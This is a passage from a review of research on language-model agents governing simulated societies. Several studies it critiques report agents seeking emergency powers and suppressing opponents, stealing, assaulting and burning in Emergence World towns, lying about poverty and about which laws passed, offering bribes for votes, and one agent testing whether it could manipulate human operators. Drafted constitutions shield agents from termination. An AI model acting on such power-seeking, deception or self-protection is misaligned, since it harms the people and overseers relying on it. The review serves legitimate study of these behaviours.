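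Kleiner's experiments give little evidence that voting itself improved welfare. They compared appointed planners, planners elected without platforms and planners elected on published platforms, all with 100 workers. Elections with platforms produced the highest final welfare when skills were evenly spread, but the appointed planner did best when skills followed the US income distribution. Elections without platforms came last both times. Because each combination had only one run, Kleiner reasonably concludes that no system clearly won.

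The welfare score can also mislead. It adds up each worker's utility divided by its pre-tax earnings, which is meant to give poorer workers more weight. Kleiner's code counts earnings below 1 as 1, so a worker with a utility of 5,000 and earnings of 5,000 adds 1 to the score, while a worker that does nothing and lives on a rebate of 500 adds 500. The score could therefore jump because a few workers stopped working, even if most of the others were worse off.

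### An index of power-seeking

In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) studied a majority's power over the political process rather than over income. Their society has ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator. Over ten legislative sessions, the agents debate, pass laws and hold elections. They face a 40 percent budget shortfall in session four and a water shortage in session nine, along with rumors that a council member is diverting water to political allies.

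The researchers measured self-serving politics with a Power-Preservation Index. A program scans speeches, bills and media reports for language in eight categories, including manipulating rules, suppressing the opposition, bypassing institutions and abusing emergency powers. For example, a proposal to ban the minority party from a debate would count. The program grades each case as low, medium or high severity, and the index combines the weighted results. The index measures what agents say and propose, so a threat can raise the score even if nobody gains power.

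The main results compare three sets of institutions.

| | Minimal charter, free debate | Fuller charter, free debate | Fuller charter, mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-Preservation Index | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Policy stability | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Change in citizen welfare | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Polarization | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The fuller charter halved the index, and adding a mediator halved it again. All three systems elected legislators by first-past-the-post, in which the candidate with the most votes wins, so the table gives no evidence about proportional representation. The agents didn't choose any of these institutions.

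The charter's effect is hard to separate from agents simply following their prompts. Srinivasan and Patapati put its principles in the prompts of the legislators and the prime minister. These principles ask agents to avoid procedural manipulation that favors incumbents and to put public welfare above "factional survival", which is close to what the index measures. The charter also included firmer constraints, such as public voting records, a supermajority for procedural changes and possible vetoes. Testing these constraints without the principles would show how much the constraints contribute.

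The mediator's effect has a similar problem. The mediator, played by GPT-4o, collects the legislators' positions and writes a compromise bill, so some of the text the program scans is the mediator's moderate prose rather than the legislators' proposals. The index could therefore have fallen without any change in the legislators' attitudes.

The records are also inconsistent. The results table gives averages and standard deviations over multiple runs, but the published configuration lists one run per combination. The sample debate under the fuller charter comes from a log whose filename refers to the minimal charter. These may be clerical errors, but they make replication more important.

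### Characters written to want power

Every version of the experiment used personas, so how much of the power-seeking came from them is unknown. Through these personas, the researchers gave the agents traumatic memories, hidden agendas and conditions under which they would abandon their principles. One of the core beliefs the researchers list is that power is the only currency that matters. During the budget debate, a legislator called Chen Chen said, "Power. That's the only currency that ever mattered in this town".

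Chen Chen's profile also predicts that he will call for "temporary" authoritarian measures at his breaking point. During the budget crisis, he proposed letting the Treasury move funds without committee approval and threatened to invoke emergency powers. The paper presents this as psychological decline under stress, but it could equally be an actor following a script. (The researchers reconstructed the printed profile partly from the agent's behavior, so some of it may describe what he did rather than what his prompt contained.)

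The same characters appear in the published debates with and without a mediator, so the personas alone don't easily explain why the scores differed. The personas could explain why there was so much power-seeking to reduce. Running the minimal charter with ordinary legislators would test that explanation directly.

S P and Kumaraguru (2026) tested a similar idea in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, using agents in government offices such as a treasury or a parliament. The agents worked under three stylized systems, labeled communist, socialist and federal, that distributed authority differently. A separate model scored the transcripts for rule-breaking and abuse, and the researchers checked its scores against human ratings of 200 segments. A run counted as a governance failure if one or more segments crossed the threshold.

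| Share of runs with a governance failure | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The socialist template, which spread authority and oversight most widely, had the lowest rates for the first three models. Extra runs with GPT-5-mini without the political labels produced a broadly similar pattern of failures, so the labels alone don't explain it.

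S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the system mattered more than the model, except where a model failed almost everywhere. Their table doesn't clearly support this, since the failure rate under the socialist template alone ranged from 10 to 100 percent depending on the model. They also suggest that sufficiently capable models overwhelm weak constraints, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed less often than a far less capable Qwen model with 4 billion parameters.

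### When the prompt supplies the goal

The tax experiments raise the same question about motive in a simpler form. Kleiner prints a prompt that gives a worker the goal of maximizing its own utility. According to the documentation for the *LLM Economist* code, workers with personas can only be "egotistical", although other workers can be altruistic or adversarial. If a worker set up to be self-interested votes to tax someone else for its own benefit, it is doing what the designers asked.

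That vote can still show whether the model can find a selfish policy and whether the voting rules let it pass, but it provides little evidence of how the model would vote without the instruction. Evidence of a model's own self-interest would have to come from prompts that assign no selfish goal. Rehm's fixed ballots without a note come closest, although adding a short note about duty or survival shifted those votes dramatically.

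No prompt is completely neutral. Even asking a model to vote as Alex gives it a character, and the human writing it was trained on describes many people who look after themselves. Calling the vote the model's own preference is safest if the vote stays the same when the name, role and wording change. The published tax and legislature experiments didn't test this.

Researchers can learn about institutions by changing the rules while keeping the agents the same. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports that rule changes altered collective outcomes even when preferences, payoff instructions and agent identities stayed fixed. Seyedin and colleagues similarly varied their elected managers' salary and whether punishment was anonymous, without giving the agents new personalities. Making punishment anonymous led most models to break more promises, with GPT-4o's rate rising from 0 to 2.4 percent.

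Deliberately selfish agents are also worth studying, since an agent that represents one user may be told to put that user first. Kleiner tested selfishness only in the workers, who were told to maximize their own utility. The planner they elected had the goal of maximizing everyone's welfare. Kleiner left a "greedy" planner, one that sets taxes to benefit itself, for future work.

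## Five simulated towns that could amend their constitution

An elected tax planner can change only tax rates, but the agents in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) had far more to vote on and far more time. Ten agents lived in a simulated town that ran around the clock for 15 days, and they could amend a constitution, redistribute credits, create tools and delete one another. The researchers work for Emergence AI, a startup that builds AI systems for businesses.

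All five towns began with the same characters, rules and resources. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played all ten agents in the first town, Gemini 3 Flash in the second, Grok 4.1 Fast in the third and GPT-5-mini in the fourth. The fifth used a mix of all four models.

### Staying alive

Each agent has an energy level that falls constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Agents recharge by going home and paying credits. They start with 3 credits and can earn more by pitching their recent achievements to their peers, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. They can also give credits to one another.

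The agents have more than 120 tools, for tasks such as browsing the internet, writing blogs and running code. Some of the tools are for committing crimes. A thief takes all of the victim's credits, up to 10, and a fire closes a building for four hours. Either crime could endanger the victim, which may then be unable to pay for energy or get into its home to recharge.

The rules forbid these acts, but the program doesn't block them and the prompt is ambiguous about them. For example, agents have to maintain a level of "Influence". The prompt lists punching and intimidating others as ways to raise it, but also describes physical violence as criminal. Akkil and colleagues included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas.

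A proposal passes when at least 70 percent of all agents support it, and its author counts as a yes. In a town of ten, the author therefore needs six other supporters, and four opponents can block the proposal. A language-model administrator then carries out the decision by editing the constitution, registering a tool or removing an agent. Most new articles are only text that the agents have to follow themselves, unlike the executable laws in Rehm's fishery.

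### How each town fared

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Share of votes in favor | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 98% | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 55 to 85% | 12 |
| Grok | 0 | 55 to 85% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | No votes | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | Near 55% | 15 |

Claude's agents passed twelve measures on the first day. By the end of the simulation they had cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and no agent had stolen anything, punched anyone or set a fire.

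Gemini's agents disagreed more often in votes and broke the rules throughout the run, but they all survived. They also talked a lot, and Akkil and colleagues labeled the town a "shared hallucination" because its agents kept up elaborate stories that had no basis in the town's records.

In Grok's town, Blackbox punched Anchor within hours of the start, and Anchor hit back in the same minute. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits. Five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day, and within four days all ten were dead.

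GPT-5-mini's agents committed almost no crimes. Proposals reached the town hall, but nobody voted on them, and all the agents died within seven days because they didn't do what they needed to survive.

The mixed town cast more votes than any other, with the least agreement of the four towns that voted. Seven of its agents died.

Gemini's town kept everyone alive despite constant crime, so survival didn't depend on orderly politics. It's unclear whether voting helped Claude's town survive, because the experiment had no version without a town hall for comparison. The fishery experiment by Rehm and the lake experiment by Gupta and colleagues both included that comparison.

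### Crime counts that don't match

The figures in the press come from Emergence AI's blog post *Emergence World*. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) repeated the post's counts of 683 crimes for Gemini's town and 183 for Grok's. The paper's tables contain different numbers.

| Town | Crimes in the blog post | Crimes in the paper's count by agent | Violations flagged by a classifier |
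|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | | 29 |
| Gemini | 683 | | 1,018 |
| Grok | 183 | | 414 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | | 23 |
| Mixed | 352 | 237 | 600 |

For the last column, Akkil and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 logged actions and flag violations. Its flags include lies, failed attempts and diary entries in which an agent recalled a crime, so they should outnumber completed crimes.

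The gap between 352 and 237 for the mixed town is harder to explain. The paper describes the 237 as punches, thefts and fires, while Emergence AI lists intimidation among the offenses it tracks on the project's GitHub page. The 237 already appear to include some intimidation, so adding it may not fully explain the gap. The paper's table gives the agent Kade three offenses, and its account of the same events describes them as one threat and two thefts.

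The fire counts don't match either. The table lists 28 fires set by Flora, while the account of the run gives 56. Another 28 fires would still leave 87 of the 115 missing crimes unexplained. The three most violent towns still rank in the same order on every count: Gemini's, the mixed town, and Grok's.

Two of the towns also had similar daily crime rates, despite their different totals. Gemini's agents averaged about 46 crimes a day over 15 days, and Grok's averaged about the same over four. Violence built up gradually in Gemini's town but was intense from the start in Grok's, and this difference may have mattered more than the average. Akkil and colleagues don't report what killed each Grok agent, so the violence may not have been the main cause of their deaths.

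### What the agents enacted

Claude's agents passed an "inaction tax" to redistribute credits from stagnant agents, a standard requiring public research claims to be testable, and a system of trust scores. They also created a market for exchanging credits and added rules on honoring wagers.

Many of these ideas came from the researchers' instructions. Flora, which proposed the inaction tax, had been instructed to push for taxes and penalties until "doing nothing is expensive". The original constitution already defined stagnation as a breach of the social contract and required verifiable evidence before any discovery could be recognized. Because the agents were at least partly elaborating on values they had been given, these laws are weak evidence that the agents had worked out what their town needed.

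Akkil and colleagues counted the new articles but didn't measure whether agents obeyed them. The effects could be surprising. For example, Claude's agents ran two experiments in which they deliberately spread false claims to see how others would react, and the town's testability standard for public claims rewarded this kind of research.

Passing a law also didn't guarantee that anything would happen. In the mixed town, agents proposed creating a new resident called Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors passed a welcome protocol anyway, and two of them published a letter telling Lux that its arrival would change everything.

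The researchers later classified a claim that Lux existed as misinformation. The agent that made it may simply have believed the town hall's record.

The agents could extend their abilities by writing new tools and submitting them to a vote. Only two tools became available this way across the five towns, and agents used them nine times in total.

### What 98 percent approval means

Emergence AI's blog post describes the voting in Claude's town as a rubber stamp. Akkil and colleagues also put it in their rubber-stamp range, which starts at 85 percent approval, but suggest that the large number of votes is a sign of active engagement. Angelo reported that all 332 votes were in favor, but the approval rate was 98 percent, which means about 325 yes votes and 7 no votes.

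The voting procedure could explain part of the agreement. A proposal passes automatically once six agents besides its author support it. If voting then stops, opponents who haven't voted yet are not recorded. The average of 5.7 votes per proposal fits this explanation well.

Early closing can't have hidden much opposition, however. If one agent had opposed all 58 proposals while everyone else supported them, and the agents had voted in random order, the opponent would have voted before the sixth yes about two-thirds of the time. That would have produced around 39 no votes instead of 7. Claude's agents really did agree, or at least very few were willing to vote no.

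The agents had little reason to vote no. They gained Influence when their own proposals passed, and voting yes on a testability standard had almost no downside for the voter, though the prompt did warn agents not to vote for everything. The constitution also required them to vote, so high turnout isn't strong evidence of engagement.

The agents may have agreed more easily because they shared a model, so each voter was judging a proposal made by another copy of the same model. But Gemini's agents also shared a model and disagreed much more. Same-model groups in Rehm's fishery also rejected most proposals, though voters there could lose far more from a law.

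The agents could also comment on proposals and revise their own before the vote, so they may have settled some disagreements by then. Counting these revisions would help distinguish consensus from automatic approval. A more direct test would be to submit a plainly bad proposal, such as one giving every credit to its author, and see whether the agents rejected it.

Akkil and colleagues' own results give little support for the approval range they treat as healthy, 55 to 85 percent. Gemini's town fell within that range and had the most crime. Grok's town was also within the range, according to the blog post, and it died out.

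### Votes for sale and false claims of poverty

Grok's agents made about 25 offers to trade something for a vote and five offers to pay an agent to harm or pressure someone else. The prompts encouraged some of this. Flora's prompt included instructions to lobby agents before votes and to use its resources to build loyalty or destabilize rivals.

Almost none of these deals went through. The researchers compared the offers with the records of votes and payments and counted only two completed vote trades in all five towns, of which both sides honored only one. In that trade, in Grok's town, Flora and Genome each cast the yes vote it had promised, and neither paid the other any credits. In the other, in the mixed town, an agent received credits for its vote but returned them and declared that it was not for sale. No bribe to harm a third agent was completed in any town.

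Passing a law by buying votes would have been difficult in any case, because an author with 3 credits needed six other votes, and one purchased vote would rarely have been enough.

Lying about money was more common. In a typical case, an agent told several others that it had no credits, was about to shut down and needed one credit from each, although the town's ledger showed it still had some. Claude's town had the most verified false claims of this kind, but it also lasted much longer than Grok's.

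| Town | Verified false claims of poverty | Days the town lasted | Claims per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 18 | 15 | 1.2 |
| Grok | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Mixed | 7 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Gemini | 3 | 15 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Claude's lead over Grok nearly disappears after accounting for run length. Repetition also inflates the counts, because a lie told to five agents counts five times. Akkil and colleagues estimate that all 29 flagged actions in Claude's town, including 11 from the two declared experiments, came from about six episodes.

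The comparison with Gemini is also uncertain because the classifier that looked for lies belonged to the same model family as Gemini's agents and may have missed more of their lies than of other agents' lies. Another eight flagged claims in Gemini's town were impossible to check. Still, Claude's agents lied to get credits even though they never stole any, so a town's crime count alone is not enough to judge it.

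Some agents also lied about which proposals had passed. In the mixed town, Flora announced that "Article 15 is ACTIVE" after the town had rejected it. In another case, 37 hours after a proposal was rejected, an agent that had voted on it claimed it had passed. If other agents believe such claims, a rejected rule can still influence them.

### The agent that voted for its own deletion

According to Emergence AI's blog post, Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal after governance and its relationships broke down. In its diary, Mira called the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

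The blog post names neither the law nor the town. An Italian account, Creatori di Futuro's *Gli agenti IA lasciati liberi tendono all'anarchia*, calls the law the Agent Removal Act and reports that Kade proposed it in response to destructive behavior by Mira and Flora. This most likely happened in the mixed town, because Claude's and Gemini's towns lost no agents in the published runs, while in the mixed town, by the paper's count, Mira and Flora committed 216 of the 237 crimes.

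If all ten agents were still alive, Mira cast the seventh yes vote. Mira could have stopped the removal at that point by voting no or not voting, although other agents might have supplied the missing vote later. Mira therefore voted against its own interest in staying alive.

Mira's reason for voting this way is much harder to establish. Its prompt made it a behavior analyst that runs social experiments, and it had been testing whether its billboard posts could manipulate the human operators. The vote could have been another experiment, or an ending that suited the character. The same model wrote the diary entry while playing the same role, so the entry isn't enough to establish the reason.

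Emergence AI calls the episode a milestone, but something similar happened in Rehm's fishery, where three Claude agents voted for a law that removed them.

### Did the neighbors change the agents?

Akkil and colleagues compared how often each model broke the rules in its own town and in the mixed one.

| Model | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|
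| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

They call these changes "normative drift", meaning that agents adopt some of the norms of those around them. Their main example is Kade, played by Claude, which committed no violations in 1,826 actions in Claude's town. In the mixed town, Flora burned down Kade's home and the library twice each. Kade then threatened Flora and stole from it twice, its only violations in 4,122 actions.

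This looks more like retaliation than a change in norms. Nobody burned Kade's home in Claude's town, so Kade might have reacted the same way there if someone had. Seeing Kade steal from an agent that had not harmed it would be stronger evidence that it had absorbed a new norm. The other Claude agent, Lovely, committed no violations and built a brick monument to the dead.

The drop for Grok is larger, but some of it may come from a change of roles. In Grok's own town, Grok played all ten characters, including Flora and Anchor, whose prompt recommends "physical confrontations". In the mixed town, Gemini played those two, and Grok played only Genome, Anvil and Blackbox. Blackbox committed nine of the ten Grok violations in the mixed town. Rotating the models through the characters would separate the effect of the roles from the effect of mixing the models.

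The model also matters. The prompt gave Kade the same role in both towns, but its violation rate was 3.6 percent in Grok's town and zero in Claude's.

The mixed town also ended with the most unequal distribution of credits. Its Gini coefficient was 0.59, compared with 0.48 in Claude's town and 0.51 in Gemini's. The gap is larger than it looks, because the calculation covers only survivors, and the standard coefficient can't exceed 0.67 for the mixed town's three. One agent must have held most of the survivors' credits, but the published figures don't show whether it earned, received or stole them.

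### Five towns, five published runs

Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times but published detailed results from only one run of each. They report that the broad outcomes were consistent across runs, but they don't give the number of runs or how much the results varied. Readers therefore can't estimate how likely it is that a difference between two towns, even a large one, arose by chance.

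The models weren't evenly matched either. The researchers chose cheaper versions because the runs were long, and the Grok version had no extended reasoning. Claude Sonnet, however, is a mid-tier model, above Anthropic's smaller Haiku line, so its better results may partly reflect greater capability.

The researchers also labeled each town's outcome themselves. By their criteria, a town collapses if it loses more than half its agents before the end. The GPT-5-mini and mixed towns both did, as did Grok's, but the researchers labeled the GPT-5-mini town "dysfunction" and the mixed town "complexity". They plan to have a language model apply the labels and compare its labels with their own.

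Emergence AI has a stake in how the results are interpreted because it argues that autonomous systems need formally verified safety software, which sets mathematically proven limits on what agents can do. It has announced a second season with larger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and a reasoning version of Grok.

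## Nomic games and tests of strategic voting

The agents in Emergence World had to keep themselves alive while they voted on laws. Other experiments leave out the town and turn lawmaking or voting into a game with known rewards, so it is easier to check whether an agent plays well. Several use ideas from Nomic, a game the philosopher Peter Suber invented in 1982.

### A game that changes its own rules

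In Nomic, changing the rules is a move. Suber explains in *A Game of Self-Amendment* that nearly all the starting rules govern how players change rules. The rule that awards points is deliberately boring, so that players will soon want to replace it. FOLDOC's *Initial Set of Rules of Nomic* lists the 16 "immutable" and 13 "mutable" rules that players start with. Players can change an immutable rule only after converting it into a mutable one. They can amend Rule 101, which requires everyone to obey the rules, in the same way.

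Nomic illustrates a puzzle about constitutions. Suppose a constitution lets two-thirds of the members amend any rule, and two-thirds vote to replace that clause with one that requires only a simple majority. The new clause is valid because the old one authorized it, but the two contradict each other. In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), Suber argues that an amendment clause can nevertheless authorize its own amendment. In *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025), Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues argue more generally that bringing in time can solve paradoxes of self-reference. On that view, the old clause governs up to the vote and the new one governs afterward, so they never apply at the same time.

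Self-amendment also matters in practice because it lets a majority make its gains permanent. In a three-player Nomic game under majority rule, for example, two players could vote themselves an advantage and then require unanimity for any further change. Rehm's fishing groups could cap catches and remove members, but they couldn't change the number of votes needed to pass a law.

Peter Romero had language models of several sizes, from two model families, play Nomic. According to PulseAugur's *LLM societies show mid-scale optimum for collective adaptation*, medium-sized models adopted rules most effectively and proposed the most varied amendments. Small models hardly made rules, while large ones tended to vote restrictively or reach gridlock, especially in groups of mixed sizes. This isn't necessarily a failure, since a group that votes down bad amendments also adopts few rules. Counting adopted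 rules is therefore of little use without also judging whether they were worth having.

### Ten models compete to write a law

*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) uses a simpler game. The agents read a short legal dilemma about AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car or the ownership of an AI-composed symphony. In each of five rounds, every agent proposes a law, argues for it, and votes for one proposal, which can be its own. All agents can see the earlier proposals, votes, arguments and scores. A winning proposal earns its author 10 points, and a tied or undecided vote gives 5 points each.

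Despite its name, NomicLaw isn't really Nomic, because the agents can't change the voting procedure or the scoring. The winning laws also never apply to the agents, so an agent loses nothing by voting for a bad one. The experiment measures who wins the contest and doesn't test how well the group governs itself.

The researchers tested ten open-source models, including DeepSeek-R1 and older models from the Llama and Gemma families. In the mixed groups, all ten played together for 120 rounds in total. In the single-model groups, five copies of one model played together for 20 rounds per model.

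Agents in mixed groups mostly voted for others. The share of a model's votes that went to itself ranged from 3 percent for Gemma3 to 44 percent for Llama3, with most models between 15 and 33 percent. Some models voted for themselves far more often when grouped with their own copies. Llama2 did so 87 percent of the time and Qwen3 74 percent.

Hota and Jokinen interpret this as insularity in groups that share a model, but the scoring could also explain it. If all five agents vote for themselves, each earns 5 points, for a total of 25, while in a round with a winner the whole group earns only 10. An agent also doesn't gain by breaking the deadlock alone, because if it votes for one of the other four while they keep voting for themselves, that agent wins and the one that switched gets nothing.

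The reported win rates imply that groups of Llama2 agents produced a winner in only 6 of 20 rounds, compared with 19 of 20 for Gemma3. If every agent scores points in an undecided round, Llama2 agents averaged about 4.1 points a round and Gemma3 agents about 2.2. Voting for oneself therefore gained points for both the individual and the group. It is unclear from the votes whether the Llama2 agents had worked this out or simply preferred their own proposals.

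### Mixed groups were also larger groups

Mixed groups had ten members and single-model groups had five, which complicates every comparison between them. The table also shows the rates that random voting would produce.

| | Mixed groups of ten | Random voting, ten agents | Single-model groups of five | Random voting, five agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent returns a vote to an earlier supporter | 16% | 10% | 45% | 20% |
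| Agent changes its vote between rounds | 72% | 90% | 43% | 80% |
| First proposer wins | 12% | about 10% | 25% | about 20% |
| Share of possible voting links used | 11% | 11% | 25% | 25% |

Group size alone determines the figures in the last row. Each of *n* agents casts one vote, and there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible links between two different agents, so the share is always 1/(*n* − 1). But Hota and Jokinen interpret the higher figure as denser mutual support among copies of a model. Group size also explains most of the difference in the first proposer's advantage.

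Single-model groups seem to have returned votes more often than chance would explain. However, the definition of a returned vote doesn't exclude an agent's vote for itself, so an agent that always votes for its own proposal might count as always returning its supporters' votes.

Coalitions shifted at nearly the same rate in both kinds of group. From one round to the next, agents moved into or out of the winning bloc 39 percent of the time in mixed groups and 36 percent in single-model groups. After joining, they stayed for 55 percent of the remaining rounds in mixed groups and 53 percent in single-model groups. These small differences don't support the paper's conclusion that mixing models made coalitions more fluid. In the introduction, the researchers also call the shifts in behavior statistically significant, but they ran significance tests only within the mixed groups.

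Within those groups, DeepSeek-R1 won 21 of the 120 rounds and Llama2 won 16, while 30 rounds had no winner. Llama3 and Gemma3 won one round each, although Llama3 voted for itself the most and Gemma3 the least. The paper still classes both as "Competitive Soloists", models that it describes as voting heavily for themselves.

DeepSeek-R1's wins could mean that it wrote better laws, argued for them better, or wrote in a style that other models like. The agents' stated reasons don't help much in telling these explanations apart, because agents mostly appealed to justice or legality however they voted. Rerunning the votes with the proposers' names removed and the arguments swapped between proposals would help.

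### Drafting a constitution without points

Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, asked agents to draft a constitution for a community of AI agents, without a contest to win. One model played every character in a session, including an Idealist, a Pragmatist, a Libertarian, a Communitarian and an expert on digital rights. A neutral Secretary compiled the text, and half the sessions included an adversary called the Hegemon. The characters debated and then voted on each clause by majority. Six model families produced 40 constitutions with 627 clauses in total.

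Most characters voted for nearly everything. The Communitarian and the Pragmatist each voted no 1.9 percent of the time, the Libertarian 14.9 percent and the Hegemon 25.4 percent. The Hegemon's opposition had no detectable effect on the themes of the finished constitutions, because one vote out of six couldn't block a clause.

The Hegemon's behavior depended on which model played it. Z-AI's Hegemon voted against 94 percent of clauses, while the Hegemons played by Mistral and a model called Elephant Alpha approved every one. Those two models weren't persuaded by the other characters but failed to play the part from the start, since they had made cooperative proposals before the debate began.

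Speaking order influenced the text more than the adversary did. The program loaded characters alphabetically by file name, so the digital-rights expert always spoke first. The expert supplied 36 percent of the clauses that the researchers could trace to a character, compared with around 15 percent for each of the other regular characters. A character that could choose the speaking order would have an advantage, even with no extra votes.

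The constitutions strongly favored AI agents. In 38 of the 40 sessions, the agents wrote clauses about terminating agents, most often to protect them from arbitrary termination. Of the 49 clauses on agents modifying themselves, 41 made it a right and none banned it. Only 33 of the 627 clauses mentioned humans.

The assignment explains much of what could look like AI agents legislating for their own kind here. It was to set out the rights and obligations of AI agents in a virtual world that they owned, with humans at most as visitors. Ricaud and Galushko note that several of the most common protections follow directly from the prompt. The drafts also did little to protect agents. Of the 86 clauses on termination, only 18 named who could end an agent, and most offered no remedy if someone did so wrongly.

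### A lottery the players can vote to change

*Nomic Fable*, from Softmax, a research lab that runs online leagues for AI agents, is closer to Suber's original game. Three players take turns proposing rule changes, debate them and decide by majority vote. A language-model judge adds the successful proposals to the rulebook and carries out the whole rulebook every turn, so the rules affect the game, unlike the winning laws in NomicLaw.

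Each turn, the game rolls a twelve-sided die and gives that many points to a random player. A successful proposal also earns a bonus from a six-sided die. The first player to reach 40 points wins, although the players can amend that number too. If no one reaches the target, the player with the most points wins when the game ends, which in league play is after 10 to 15 turns.

The twelve-sided die averages 6.5 points, so a random player can expect 6.5 / 3, or about 2.2 points a turn. Two players who vote to split the windfall between themselves average 3.25 points each.

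| Average windfall per turn | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original lottery | 2.17 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| A and B split it equally | 3.25 | 3.25 | 0 |
| C offers B 70 percent and keeps the rest | 0 | 4.55 | 1.95 |

At 3.25 points a turn, a player reaches 40 points in a little over 12 turns, which is within the length of a league game, while at 2.17 it would take more than 18. The split also raises each partner's chance of winning from about one in three to about one in two, if nothing else changes.

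The last row shows that C can break up this alliance with a better offer, just as the losing agent can when a majority votes to take its money. A and B can prevent this if the rules let them switch to unanimity as soon as their split passes, because A can then veto any deal between B and C.

The six-sided die gives players another reason to cooperate. If the bonus goes to the proposer, two players can agree to pass each other's proposals whatever they contain. Each proposal that passes then earns its proposer 3.5 points on average, which is more than a player's expected windfall for the turn.

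One league game listed by Softmax ended with a player called daveey winning with 89. If 89 is the point total, the players must have changed the rules, because the highest possible score under the original rules was 57. A player with 39 points could gain at most 12 from the windfall and 6 from the bonus, and the game would then end. The score is not enough to tell which rule changed, who voted for it, or whether the third player lost out.

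Even a full record of exploitation would be weak evidence of what language models do by default, because people build the player programs, as Softmax's *Platform overview* explains, and they build them to win. A successful alliance could come from the model, the program designer's instructions, or ordinary code around the model. The league is better suited to showing which strategies a set of rules allows. Softmax runs related games for the same purpose, including one in which an elected consul taxes everyone and divides the treasury.

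### Elections with a known best ballot

In Nomic the best move is hard to identify, because a rule's value depends on what the other players do later. In a small election with known ballots, a computer can check which vote is best. Suppose a voter prefers C to B and B to A, four other voters have cast two votes for A and two for B, and A wins ties. An honest vote for C leaves A and B tied, so A wins, but a vote for B makes B win, which the voter prefers.

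Voting theorists call this strategic voting or manipulation. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every deterministic voting rule with at least three possible winners sometimes allows it, unless one voter is a dictator. The theorem applies when voters may rank the options in any order. It does not apply to the median rule in Gupta and colleagues' programmed lake, because each agent there has one preferred limit and likes other limits less the further they are from it.

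*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from such elections. The model receives its assigned preferences, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order, then submits a ballot. A program called the oracle has already tried every possible ballot (at most 120) and recorded which improve the result for that voter.

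The benchmark covers five voting rules and elections with three, four or five candidates. Each combination has 20 elections in which a dishonest ballot would help and 20 in which none would:

5 rules × 3 candidate counts × 2 types × 20 elections = 600 elections

The paper describes a plan to run four models with four different prompts, which would produce 9,600 ballots. It includes the oracle's calculations but reports no results from language models. It also gives the scores that simple strategies would earn. Always voting honestly finds none of the profitable lies, picking a ballot at random finds 22 percent, and the oracle finds all of them.

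| Voting rule | How a candidate wins | Random ballots that improve the result | Average gain from the best ballot, in ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | 26.9% | 1.32 |
| Borda | Most points, with more for higher ranks | 12.8% | 1.32 |
| Approval | Most voters approving | 18.7% | 1.10 |
| Instant runoff | Survives repeated elimination of the candidate with the fewest first places | 29.9% | 1.32 |
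| Copeland | Best record in one-on-one comparisons | 21.7% | 1.25 |

Interpreting the results will require these baselines. A model that found profitable lies in 20 percent of elections would be doing better than chance under Borda but worse than chance under instant runoff. Raw success rates would therefore be a poor guide to which voting rule is easiest for models to manipulate.

One of the planned measures counts a ballot as a false manipulation if it differs from the honest ballot in an election where lying can't help. This is a flaw under plurality voting, which counts only first choices. A model that ranks its true favorite first but mixes up the order of the rest would be recorded as attempting to manipulate, although its vote is effectively honest.

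The prompts also leave out an important case, in which the model is simply given a description of the election and asked to vote. One prompt asks the model to vote according to its true preferences, another mentions that honest voting is important, and the other two ask for the ballot that gets the voter the best possible winner. These prompts can measure how well a model manipulates and whether it follows instructions.

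### Offers that could not pass

Whoever decides what goes on the ballot has some of the power in a vote. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) tested this with three representatives, all played by the same model and each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One of them, the agenda setter, makes the only final offer. All three then vote, and if the offer fails, each group gets a fallback payoff.

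Ali tested GPT-4.1 under majority rule and unanimity in 12 games where the groups' interests conflicted. Each game offered eight plans, and only one, a compromise, benefited all three groups. Each game ran twice under each voting rule, once with the other representatives' messages visible and once without, for 24 votes per rule.

Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and all 15 left one group worse off than the fallback would have. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone, so the rule prevented exploitation mainly by preventing agreement. Even so, across all 18 games, including six in which interests were aligned, unanimity raised the worst-off group's payoff by an average of 5.1 points on a 100-point scale.

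Ali then used a newer model, Qwen3-Next-80B, to find out why compromises failed under unanimity. These games had four plans, and the representative who stood to lose could publicly request one before the agenda setter made its offer. One game had these payoffs:

| Plan | Agenda setter | Representative making the request | Third representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Offered plan | 77 | 33 | 71 |
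| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |

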